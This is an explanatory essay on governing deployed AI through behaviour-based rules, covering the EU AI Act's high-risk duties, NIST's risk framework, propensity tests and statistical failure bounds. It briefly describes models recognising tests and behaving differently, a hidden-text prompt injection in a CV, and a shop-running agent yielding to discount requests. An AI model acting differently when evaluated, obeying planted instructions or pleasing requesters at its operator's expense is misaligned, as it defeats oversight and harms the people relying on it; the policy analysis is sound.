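# Governing deployed AI by its behaviour: risk rules that do not assess a system's values

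## What behaviour-based rules check and what they leave out

Organisations use artificial intelligence to decide who gets a loan, read medical scans, sort job applications and answer questions from the public. Most laws, standards and supervisory guidance for these systems in use set requirements for how well a system performs, what it outputs, and what safeguards its developer and user place around it. A set of such rules is a behaviour-based regime. It can be strict and run to hundreds of pages without requiring anyone to find out what the system is disposed to favour when its instructions don't cover a situation.

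Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants on their income, debts and repayment history, and refuses those who score below a cutoff. The EU AI Act classifies scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A regulator examining the model will want to know how often its scores are wrong and for which applicants, and will ask for documentation of its training data, purpose and known weaknesses. The bank also needs someone who can review and overturn refusals, and someone who keeps measuring error rates after launch in case the applicants or the economy change. If the bank meets these requirements, it may use the model.

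The regulator never asks what the model favours, such as whether it leans towards refusal when a file contains little information. For a scoring formula the question sounds odd, and the bank could fairly reply that the error rates already capture whatever matters. That reply is harder to defend once the bank replaces the formula with an assistant that runs on a language model, reads the file, writes to the applicant for missing papers and recommends a decision. No instructions cover every such exchange. If an applicant asks to borrow more than she needs, something in the model determines whether the assistant points this out.

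### Two meanings of "values"

Discussions of values in AI regulation conflate two different things. The first is the values of the people who make the rules. No test can determine, for example, how many creditworthy applicants a bank may wrongly refuse in order to avoid one bad loan. In *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, Levy and Perl (2026) insist that a public authority must set the acceptable probability of failure before a system can pass or fail any test. They compare this choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate so that people can get around.

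Regulators also make value judgments before they set the threshold. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, borrows a list of five tasks for any risk-based regulator from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: define who or what is at risk, decide what level of risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. Fry argues that the notion of risk itself implies a view about whose interests matter most. That seems right for lending, where a regulator's assessment of the same model will depend on whether the regulator counts defaults, wrongful refusals, or both.

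The second meaning of "values", used from here on, is the stable dispositions that determine what a system favours when its instructions do not settle the matter. The word implies nothing about whether the system is conscious. A behaviour-based regime reflects many human values but may still include no value assessment, meaning an attempt to establish the system's own dispositions.

A firm's values can differ from those of its AI tool. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, describe a firm with bad aims whose tool pursues those aims, a firm with acceptable aims whose tool has learned a different objective, and a tool that defies both the firm and the regulator. They want regulators to consider whether the firm has conveyed suitable objectives to the tool in training, for example through the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. This comes closer to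 assessing the system's values than most regulatory proposals do. But a loss function reflects what the developers aimed for, and training may have produced different dispositions.

### Performance, propensity and internals

Behavioural tests can tell regulators about a system's values as well as its actions, because dispositions show in behaviour and people can test for them. Researchers call what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do, its propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already directs developers' attention to propensities.

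*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system can find the most productive allocation, but a bias about age or gender distorts its choices whenever it has that information. It would still get full marks on a test of allocation skill that left out age and gender.

Their second example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system takes the long shot and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, and both may be perfectly able to do the multiplication. More capability generally helps on a task, whereas a propensity can do damage by being too strong or too weak. The formula that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose reflects this:

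P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the system's position on a scale such as risk aversion, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. σ is the S-shaped logistic function, a sets how sharply success falls at the limits, and A rescales the curve so it peaks at 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1, leaving the ordinary curve for a capability.

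The researchers wrote easy multiple-choice questions, so that lack of ability would not distort the results, and pushed models from six families towards one pole or the other of four propensities. Estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. The evidence is limited, partly because one of the four propensities was a preference for red over blue. The researchers had also induced the tendencies themselves, and measuring an induced tendency is easier than finding one that nobody suspects. Still, the work shows that evaluators can test disposition in the same way as performance, by setting tasks, scoring answers and estimating a number.

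Such a number could matter a good deal for the loan assistant. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an agent (a system that acts towards a goal with little human direction) may have a very different tolerance for particular risks from the firm that uses it, and that the firm may find the difference hard to spot or correct.

Evidence can also come from a model's internals, meaning its learned weights and the activity they produce, but regulators have practical reasons to do without it. Levy and Perl explain that certifiers can read the code of conventional software, whereas a neural network's behaviour is spread over weight matrices that are hard to read that way. Exact mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour become unmanageable beyond a few thousand neurons, and they need full access to the model, which commercial developers rarely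 give. Levy and Perl therefore propose an acceptance test that samples the model's behaviour without examining its internals.

The important distinction for behaviour-based rules is between testing how well a system does its task and testing what it is disposed to do. Both kinds of test can rely on behaviour alone, but existing rules mostly require only the first.

### Three kinds of rule

Rules also differ in which stage of a firm's work they regulate. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three types. A performance-based rule sets a required result, such as a ceiling on the share of creditworthy applicants a bank turns away. A technology-based rule, such as a ban on using race as an input, prescribes a design or method. A management-based rule requires the firm to work out what could go wrong, choose safeguards, write procedures, monitor how they work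 and correct problems.

In their analysis, performance rules need a regulator who can measure the result cheaply, and technology rules need similar firms with stable methods. Where neither condition holds, the case for management rules is strong. Meat inspection in the United States adopted management rules. Inspectors who looked at carcasses and smelled them could not easily detect microbes, and in 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require processors to find the critical points in their own production, set a limit at each one, and act when a measurement crossed it.

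AI fits that description fairly well. Coglianese and Crum point out that a ban on racial variables achieves little if the model can pick up much the same information from postal codes. A standard braking test would suit an AI-assisted brake, but they see no comparable test for a language model with countless uses. They class the EU AI Act's high-risk rules as largely management-based and find the same approach in the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the United States standards agency. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) finds that almost all Western AI regulation so far is management-based.

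Any of the three forms of rule could include an assessment of values, but the rules as written leave it out. For example, a performance rule could cap how often a loan assistant talks applicants into borrowing more, and a management rule could require propensity tests. However, a management rule leaves the firm to identify most of the hazards, so whether anyone examines the system's dispositions depends on whether the firm thinks of them and wants to know about them.

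The record of such rules elsewhere gives some grounds for optimism. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey of Massachusetts plants that had to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but did not have to carry out the plans. About 80% said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, though the survey relied on the plants' own reports. The planning was also meant to find reductions that made economic sense for the plants, whereas a bank has less reason to look for a tendency in its AI system that sells loans.

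### The common sequence

Behaviour-based regimes in different fields follow similar steps in much the same order. Reed and colleagues compared British rules for online platforms, data protection law, British financial regulation and the EU AI Act, and found four shared stages: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, and correct what fails. The sequence for the bank, with the purpose and measurements included, is as follows.

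| Step | What the developer or user settles | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The use for which the provider supplies and tests the system | Ranking applicants for personal loans by risk of default |
| Risk | What could go wrong, and for whom | Refusing people who would have repaid |
| Metric | A quantity that tracks the risk | Share of test applications refused against the bank's own lending policy |
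| Acceptance threshold | The value at which the system is good enough | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Control | A safeguard outside the model | A loan officer reviews every refusal near the cutoff |
| Monitoring | Measurement after launch | Monthly error rates, with an alarm if they rise |

Human values enter most openly at the acceptance threshold, where the regimes offer little guidance. Levy and Perl find no major AI framework that sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, whereas in aviation a safety-critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion working hours. The system's own values could enter at the second and third steps, if somebody listed a disposition as a risk and chose a metric for it. If nobody does, the later steps will not cover that disposition, because a threshold applies only to a chosen metric. Monitoring might still detect the consequences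 if they affect a quantity the bank already tracks.

### What a clean test record proves

Much of the sequence rests on tests before launch, so it matters how much a good result can establish. Suppose the bank runs its model on 3,000 test applications and finds no failure, a failure being a refusal that breaks its lending policy. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

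(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes a number of trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by that number, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 trials, the bound is 0.1%, which would allow about 1,000 failures in a million loan decisions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies by the number of decisions to estimate failures at the scale of real use. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out rates below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

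The bound is inversely proportional to the number of clean trials, so the bank would need 3 million of them to lower it to one failure in a million decisions. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Ruling out frequent failures takes far fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact form of the same formula to a simulated control task, where about 45 clean runs are enough to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

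Clean results on a safety benchmark are good evidence about common harms but poor evidence about rare ones. If a system responds harmlessly to all 520 test prompts, the result shifts the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14. When the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. This supports the argument in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that some critics go too far when they take the weakness against rare failures as proof that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Such tests suit a loan model, whose mistakes are mostly frequent and modest, better than they would suit an agent with authority to move the bank's money.

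All of this holds under two assumptions. One is that the inputs in deployment resemble those in the test. If a bank tests its system on loan applications from a boom and then lends in a recession, its bound applies to a population it no longer serves. Testing 3,000 near-copies of one application also does not amount to 3,000 independent trials. More sophisticated statistics still require representative test inputs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that lets testers stop once the chance of meeting a failure they have not yet seen is provably below a chosen limit, but the proof covers only inputs drawn from the distribution they sampled. With language models, even small differences between test and deployment inputs can matter. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which minor format changes that preserved meaning made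 leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

The other assumption is that the system acts the same way in testing and in deployment. This is almost certain for the scoring formula, because the same figures give the same score in either setting. But the text of a test may contain signs that it is a test, and some language models recognise them, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Kaur points out that if a model settles on one strategy once it infers that it is being tested, no number of trials can reveal more than that strategy allows. The bank's 3,000 clean trials would then measure how the assistant treats applicants it takes to be fictional. The 3/n calculation relies on the assistant treating real applicants the same way, which depends on its dispositions.

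## The EU AI Act: a hiring system under the high-risk rules

The EU AI Act legally requires the steps that behaviour-based regimes share. Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a retail chain uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. Under the Act, the retail chain is the deployer and the software company is the provider, which must do most of the work.

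Neither company has to comply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to work through technical standards and guidelines, many of which are unfinished. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended articles in marked-up form.

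### Does the tool count as high-risk?

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The list includes employment tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task such as converting CVs to a common format. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which roughly means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically. Ranking applicants by their likely job performance is profiling, so a system that does this remains high-risk.

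A provider that claims the exemption writes up its own reasoning and registers the system. National authorities can ask for the document, but nobody has to approve it before the system goes on sale.

Classification gets harder when an employer uses a general chatbot to rank CVs. The European Commission was due to issue classification guidelines by 2 February 2026 and published a draft on 19 May. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under Article 25, an employer who repurposes a chatbot in this way becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then give the employer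 documentation, technical access and information about known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Risks and thresholds

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, and revise the analysis as data come in from customers. For the CV tool, the obvious risk is unlawful discrimination. The provider must also test the tool before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined in advance. The evidence is a risk file containing the test results, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is sufficient.

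The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Article 9(5) requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without saying who judges. A provider might compare shortlisting rates for equally qualified applicants with and without a career break. It could allow a gap of 2 percentage points or 10, and either threshold might satisfy the rule if the provider can argue that it suits the tool's purpose. If 5,000 people with a career break apply each year, up to 100 of them could lose an interview because of the break under the first threshold, and up to 500 under the second. Deciding how many is acceptable is a value judgment, but it will look like a technical setting in the provider's file.

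### Accurate at predicting what?

Article 10 requires the data that the provider uses to train and test the tool to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider records its design choices, where the data came from, how people labelled them, and its assumptions about what they measure. It also examines the data for biases that could harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It may exceptionally process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, if it needs them to detect and correct bias. The evidence of compliance is again the provider's own documentation.

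The most consequential design choice for a hiring tool is probably the target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. No database records who is a good employee. The provider has to choose a stand-in, something measurable that it uses in place of the quality the employer cares about. Suppose it has ten years of CVs from the chain's past hires and the ratings that managers gave them after a year. Each rating reflects both the person's work and the manager's preferences:

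rating = performance + preference

A well-trained model predicts the average rating of people with similar CVs, so for a CV x its score approaches

E[rating | x] = E[performance | x] + E[preference | x]

where E[· | x] means the average among people whose CVs look like x. Any preference that correlates with something on the CV therefore ends up in the score.

Suppose staff with and without a career break perform equally well, at 3.8 on a five-point scale, but managers rate those with a break 0.4 lower. A model trained on these ratings will predict about 3.8 for one group and 3.4 for the other. When the provider tests it on held-back ratings from the same managers, the predictions will match. A fairer model that predicted 3.8 for both groups would differ from the managers' ratings of staff with a break by 0.4 on average. The biased model would therefore score better on an accuracy test, and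 collecting more ratings from the same managers wouldn't change that.

Other targets have problems of their own:

| Target | What the model learns to favour | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' ratings after a year | People whom managers liked working with | The managers' preferences, fair or unfair |
| Still employed after two years | People who stay | A penalty for groups who left because the chain treated them badly |
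| Sales per hour | People who sold a lot | Credit for working in a busy shop, and none for training colleagues |
| Past invitations to interview | People whom recruiters used to pick | The recruiters' habits, with no evidence about the work itself |

The first three also share a data gap, since the chain has no ratings, tenure or sales figures for people it turned down. If past recruiters rarely hired anyone without a degree, the provider can't check whether the model underrates applicants without one.

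The tool's tendency to mark down career breaks counts as one of its values, even though nobody instructed it to do so. The bias examination in Article 10 comes closer to a value assessment than any other high-risk rule. A provider could carry it out by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the career break, which amounts to a propensity test. Women take more career breaks than men, so the result would be relevant to sex discrimination, and a careful provider would check for this tendency.

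However, the provider has no duty to look for a preference for confident prose or for applicants who list team sports if that preference does not affect fundamental rights or break discrimination law. The provider must also record that it treats ratings as a measure of performance, but it does not need the employer or the applicants to agree. Measures of fairness can conflict, so even a provider that looks hard for bias must choose which kind to minimise.

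### What the employer learns and can do

Before the sale, the provider draws up a technical file under Article 11 that demonstrates compliance, and keeps it up to date. Small and mid-sized companies can use a simplified form. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically so that people can later trace how it functioned. The provider keeps the file for ten years, and whichever company controls the logs keeps them for at least six months. National authorities can demand both with a reasoned request. The logs might show that the tool ranked an applicant 140th on a certain day, but not necessarily why.

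Employers learn about the tool mainly from the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the provider to state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy with its metrics, and the known circumstances in which the tool may create risks. The provider has to give results for particular groups of people, and details of the training data, only "when appropriate". A retail chain could therefore read that the tool is 87% accurate without learning that the figure measures agreement with other managers' ratings, though a sensible buyer would ask what it measures.

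Under Article 14 the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer's staff should be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The provider shows compliance through the tool's interface and the oversight measures described in its instructions, while the employer is responsible for assigning competent people to the job. One reviewer is enough for a CV tool, whereas remote biometric identification generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

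This safeguard works better against individual errors than against a general tendency in the rankings. A recruiter with 400 applications will probably read the top 20. She may notice that the person in third place lacks a required licence, but she has little reason to open number 180 and check why it ranked there. Reed and colleagues warn that people in this position may at some point stop exercising independent judgment and approve what the system recommends. Even a diligent recruiter needs some idea of what a good ranking looks like. If her idea resembles that of the managers who produced the ratings, the tool's rankings will seem sensible to her.

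### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance on all three. The provider meets this requirement with test reports and declares the accuracy figures in the instructions. The Act does not set the metric or the level, since the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

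Two of the more specific requirements suit a hiring tool well. If the tool keeps learning after it is sold, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become later training data. That could easily happen here, because the tool influences who gets hired and only those people receive ratings. The provider must also guard against inputs designed to make the model fail. An applicant might hide white text in a CV telling a language model to rank it first. The provider can test for this without deciding who deserves an interview.

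### Who signs off

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures covering areas such as design, testing, data, record-keeping and staff responsibilities. Small companies can use a simpler one. The quality management system and the technical file are the main evidence in the conformity assessment, the formal check that an AI system meets the requirements before it goes on the market.

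The provider of the CV tool carries out that check itself. Under Article 43, a notified body (an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products) may have a role only for biometric systems and for AI in products whose own safety laws call for one. For every other area on the Annex III list, including employment, the provider follows an internal control procedure, then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. A substantial modification of the tool triggers a new assessment. The Commission can later bring outside assessors into the other areas, taking account of how well internal control has worked.

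Self-assessment would be less worrying if providers had detailed standards to assess against. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard written by European bodies at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply. White & Case report that many of the relevant standards are still in development. If they are too late or address fundamental rights poorly, the Commission can adopt common specifications. Until then, the provider has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Standards could help by prescribing test methods and perhaps thresholds, but they are less likely to determine whether a shop should value sales over loyalty.

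The employer's duties under Article 26 are lighter. The employer must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversight, make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the tool and keep the logs. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool to help make decisions about them, and if the tool affects its own workers, it must tell them and their representatives. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

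Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect and how it might harm them, who will oversee it, and how they will handle complaints. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. A city council that bought the CV tool would have to do the assessment, as would the bank with its loan model, but the retail chain, like most private employers using such a tool, would not.

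After the sale, the provider collects and analyses data on how the tool performs (Article 72) and reports serious incidents to the authorities (Article 73). An employer that discovers a serious incident informs the provider first and then the authorities. Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so discriminatory rejections could qualify. Someone has to notice the discrimination before it can be reported, but a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and the employer never finds out how well she would have done the job. Skewed rankings may show up in statistics on thousands of applicants if the provider or the employer compiles them.

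### A failure rate fixed in advance

Levy and Perl propose a certification scheme that needs no access to a model's internals and would replace the provider's private judgment about acceptable risk with a public number. A public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure, δ, and an input domain, ε, which is the range of variation the system must cope with. The developer then runs a statistical test that puts an upper bound on the failure rate within that domain. The system is certified if the bound does not exceed δ.

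For a CV tool, the authority might set δ at 1% and define ε as changes of wording and layout that leave the applicant's qualifications the same. The tool would fail whenever such a change made it reject a suitable applicant.

The test uses two existing methods called RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, generates many slightly altered copies and records how much confidence the model places in its favourite wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, RoMA can use their mean μ and standard deviation s to estimate how often a wrong answer would cross a confidence threshold t:

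p = 1 − Φ((t − μ)/s)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method thus estimates the frequency of failures from the shape of the curve, even if none of the copies produced one. gRoMA repeats this for n randomly drawn inputs and averages the results to get p̄. Finally it adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities. With a probability of at least 1 − α, the true rate P satisfies

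P ≤ p̄ + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

An outside body could rerun the test on the CV tool and confirm or overturn the certificate, which would be hard to do from a file of written procedures. This is an advantage over a conformity assessment in which the provider chooses the threshold and then reports meeting it.

Hoeffding's bound holds for almost any data, but its margin is wide, so certification takes many samples. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence takes about 23,000 sampled inputs, even if none of them fails. Counting failures directly, with the formula for clean test records, would take only about 460 clean trials. Levy and Perl illustrate their framework with an automatic braking system that has to meet aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They note that the developer can calculate the required sample in advance. If the margin can be no wider than one in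 a billion, the sample is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which no one could test. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative and may force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. They offer the braking example as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real deployed system to future work.

RoMA's assumption that scores follow a bell curve is another weak point. Researchers compared RoMA with exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, and its estimates were within 1% of the true values. This is encouraging for thresholds of a few percent, but it doesn't support thresholds as fine as one in a billion. With language models, random typing errors often produce scores that don't fit the curve even after rescaling. The estimates remained close in one comparison, at 94.44% against a true 94.61%, but the formal guarantee no longer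 holds without the normal distribution. A CV tool built on a language model would face this problem from the start. Its developer could narrow the domain until the scores fit and flag the rest as uncertified, or test every possible input, which is feasible only in small domains.

Levy and Perl state that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, inputs outside the domain, explainability or fairness, and that it lapses if conditions change materially. For hiring, excluding fairness is hard to accept. gRoMA examines only inputs that the model has classified correctly, meaning in agreement with the label. If the labels come from managers who mark down career breaks, a tool that always does the same, whatever the wording of the CV, is stable and could pass with an excellent score. The authority could in principle define ε to include adding or removing a career break, so that a change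 in ranking counts as a failure, but this would turn the certificate into a test of that one disposition.

### What happens with agents

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the measures in Article 15 of the Act fit agents badly. Accuracy requires a standard of correctness, which some tasks lack. In their example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance may have to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is clearly correct. Consistency helps little, because in practice testers measure it as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Robustness comes closest, since it concerns stable behaviour as conditions change. But the Act's text focuses on technical faults and remedies such as backup systems, and an agent can pursue its goal in ways the user never intended without a technical fault.

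Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what staff wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked for them and ended the month with a loss. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Gardhouse and colleagues treat this as uneven competence that was hard to predict. It is also plausible that the agent could calculate a margin well but was too inclined to please whoever was asking, which a test of its arithmetic would not have detected.

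The provider could likewise turn the CV tool into an agent that writes to applicants, asks for missing details and closes the files of those who don't respond. The agent's dispositions would then influence how patient it is and how hard it presses someone who hesitates to explain a gap in her career. The employer decides which tools and permissions the agent gets, but its main duties concerning performance are to monitor the system and keep logs. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that the Act requires so little of the party that may have the most control over an agent in use.

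Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act's measures suit tasks with a fixed standard, such as recognising images or predicting credit defaults, and much of the AI that companies use to make decisions about people is of this type. Their objection to accuracy also applies to systems that aren't agents. A simple formula for allocating housing assistance would have no correct answer to be measured against, and neither does a CV ranking. The problem arises because the goal is contested, so it affects any regime that relies on accuracy, not just the Act.

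Beyond Article 15, the Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, including loss of control. Gardhouse and colleagues regard this requirement as the Act's most significant response to the performance problems of agents. They describe Article 9 as a partial corrective because it requires the provider to look for risks throughout the system's life without tying the search to accuracy or any other metric.

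Article 9 may reach further than they suggest. It covers "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and each published failure adds to what a provider ought to foresee. After the vending machine experiments, a provider of a hiring agent could hardly claim that nobody knew agents might give in to persistent requests. It would have good reason to list that tendency as a risk and test for it. The Act would then, in effect, require an assessment of one of the system's values.

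The main obstacle is Article 9(3), which limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A company that trains its own model can try to change the model's dispositions. A small provider that builds its hiring agent on someone else's model can adjust the instructions, restrict the agent's permissions and warn the employer, but those dispositions will probably remain.

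## The NIST framework: seven measurable characteristics in place of values

Unlike the EU AI Act, the best-known American framework for managing AI risk is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after a 2020 law directed it to write one. The work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's overview page for the framework. The framework covers every sector and every type of AI, and an organisation can adopt all or part of it.

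The framework splits trustworthiness into seven characteristics, such as safety and fairness, which organisations can evaluate separately. Because the list is broad, it is a good test of how far measurable qualities can replace a value assessment.

### Four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions, which together contain 72 desired outcomes. The bank from the first section, which now uses a language model as its loan assistant, would go through the functions roughly as follows.

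- **Govern.** The bank assigns responsibility for AI risk, trains its staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them. This function runs through the other three.
- **Map.** It writes down the assistant's purpose and users, whom the assistant could harm, the limits of what it knows, and how much risk the bank will tolerate. It can then make a first decision about whether to go ahead.
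- **Measure.** It picks metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant. It tests the assistant before launch and regularly in use, a stage on which NIST has also written a separate report, AI 800-4.
- **Manage.** It decides whether the assistant achieves its purpose and whether to deploy it, ranks the risks, and chooses to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also needs a way to switch the assistant off if its behaviour doesn't fit the intended use.

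NIST states that the outcomes are not a checklist, and organisations may select the ones they want.

The measure function's wording is stricter for some characteristics than for others. An organisation has to demonstrate that its system is valid and safe, and the remaining safety risk must not exceed the organisation's own tolerance. For security, transparency, privacy and fairness, it only has to examine the matter and document what it finds. A bank that finds and documents a large gap in refusals between two ethnic groups has achieved the fairness outcome. The bank decides under the manage function whether to act on the gap.

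Another outcome, which probably gets less attention than it deserves, is that organisations should document any risk or characteristic they will not or cannot measure. A bank could record that it has not established whether its assistant encourages people to borrow more than they need, which would at least warn anyone who reads the file. But the bank can only record gaps that somebody there has noticed.

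### What each characteristic stands in for

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines the seven characteristics, often in words taken from international standards. Organisations can examine each one in place of a value they can't measure directly. NIST leaves the choice of metrics to the organisation, so the ones below are common examples.

| Characteristic | NIST's definition, in brief | Value it stands in for | A metric in use | What the metric misses |
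|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of a specific use, and it performs without failure for a given time under given conditions | Getting things right | Error rate on held-back test cases | Whether the answers marked "correct" are the right ones |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Protection from harm | Harmful replies per 1,000 test prompts | Rare harms, and harms nobody listed |
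| Secure and resilient | The system withstands attacks and unexpected events, keeps out unauthorised users, and recovers or degrades safely | Being dependable when someone interferes | Share of attempted attacks that succeed | Attacks nobody tried, and harm to authorised users |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get suitable information about the system and its outputs, so that someone can answer for the results | Responsibility | Share of items completed on a disclosure checklist | Whether anyone uses the information |
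| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means for its purpose | Being given reasons | How often a simple explanatory model predicts the system's output | Whether the explanation gives the real cause |
| Privacy-enhanced | Norms and practices safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Control over one's own life | A cap on how much one person's data can change the results | What the system infers about people outside the data |
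| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation addresses harmful bias and discrimination, out of concern for equality and equity | Justice | Ratio of approval rates between groups | Which kind of equality matters, and who was unable to apply |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. It defines accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true", and the second part of that definition applies to many AI systems. A loan model can be compared with what borrowers repaid, but for the CV tool the accepted values were managers' ratings, which included the managers' preferences.

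NIST has put much of its recent effort into measuring this first characteristic better. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes AI 800-3, a publication that separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. A model that gets 164 out of 200 questions right has an accuracy of 82% on that benchmark. If the 200 questions are a random sample of a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that population is about 77% to 87%. A buyer who wants to know how the model will do on new questions needs the range.

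Models can also do well on a test because its questions were in their training data. A programme that NIST started in July 2026 therefore evaluates models on data that developers can't see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, which suit such a test because many questions in these subjects have answers that experts can check. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that in another draft, AI 800-2, NIST recommends automated benchmarks for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers and finds them less effective for subjective tasks. Much of what the loan assistant does, such as deciding how firmly to warn someone about debt, is subjective.

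In security testing, the difficulty is instead that attackers adapt. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft (Hamin et al., 2026), classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This helps testers cover the known types of attack, but an attack success rate of zero applies only to the attacks they tried. NIST (2026) has also announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presents it as support for monitoring and updating AI security continuously. On that view, a good score before launch would count for less than a record of finding and fixing new weaknesses quickly.

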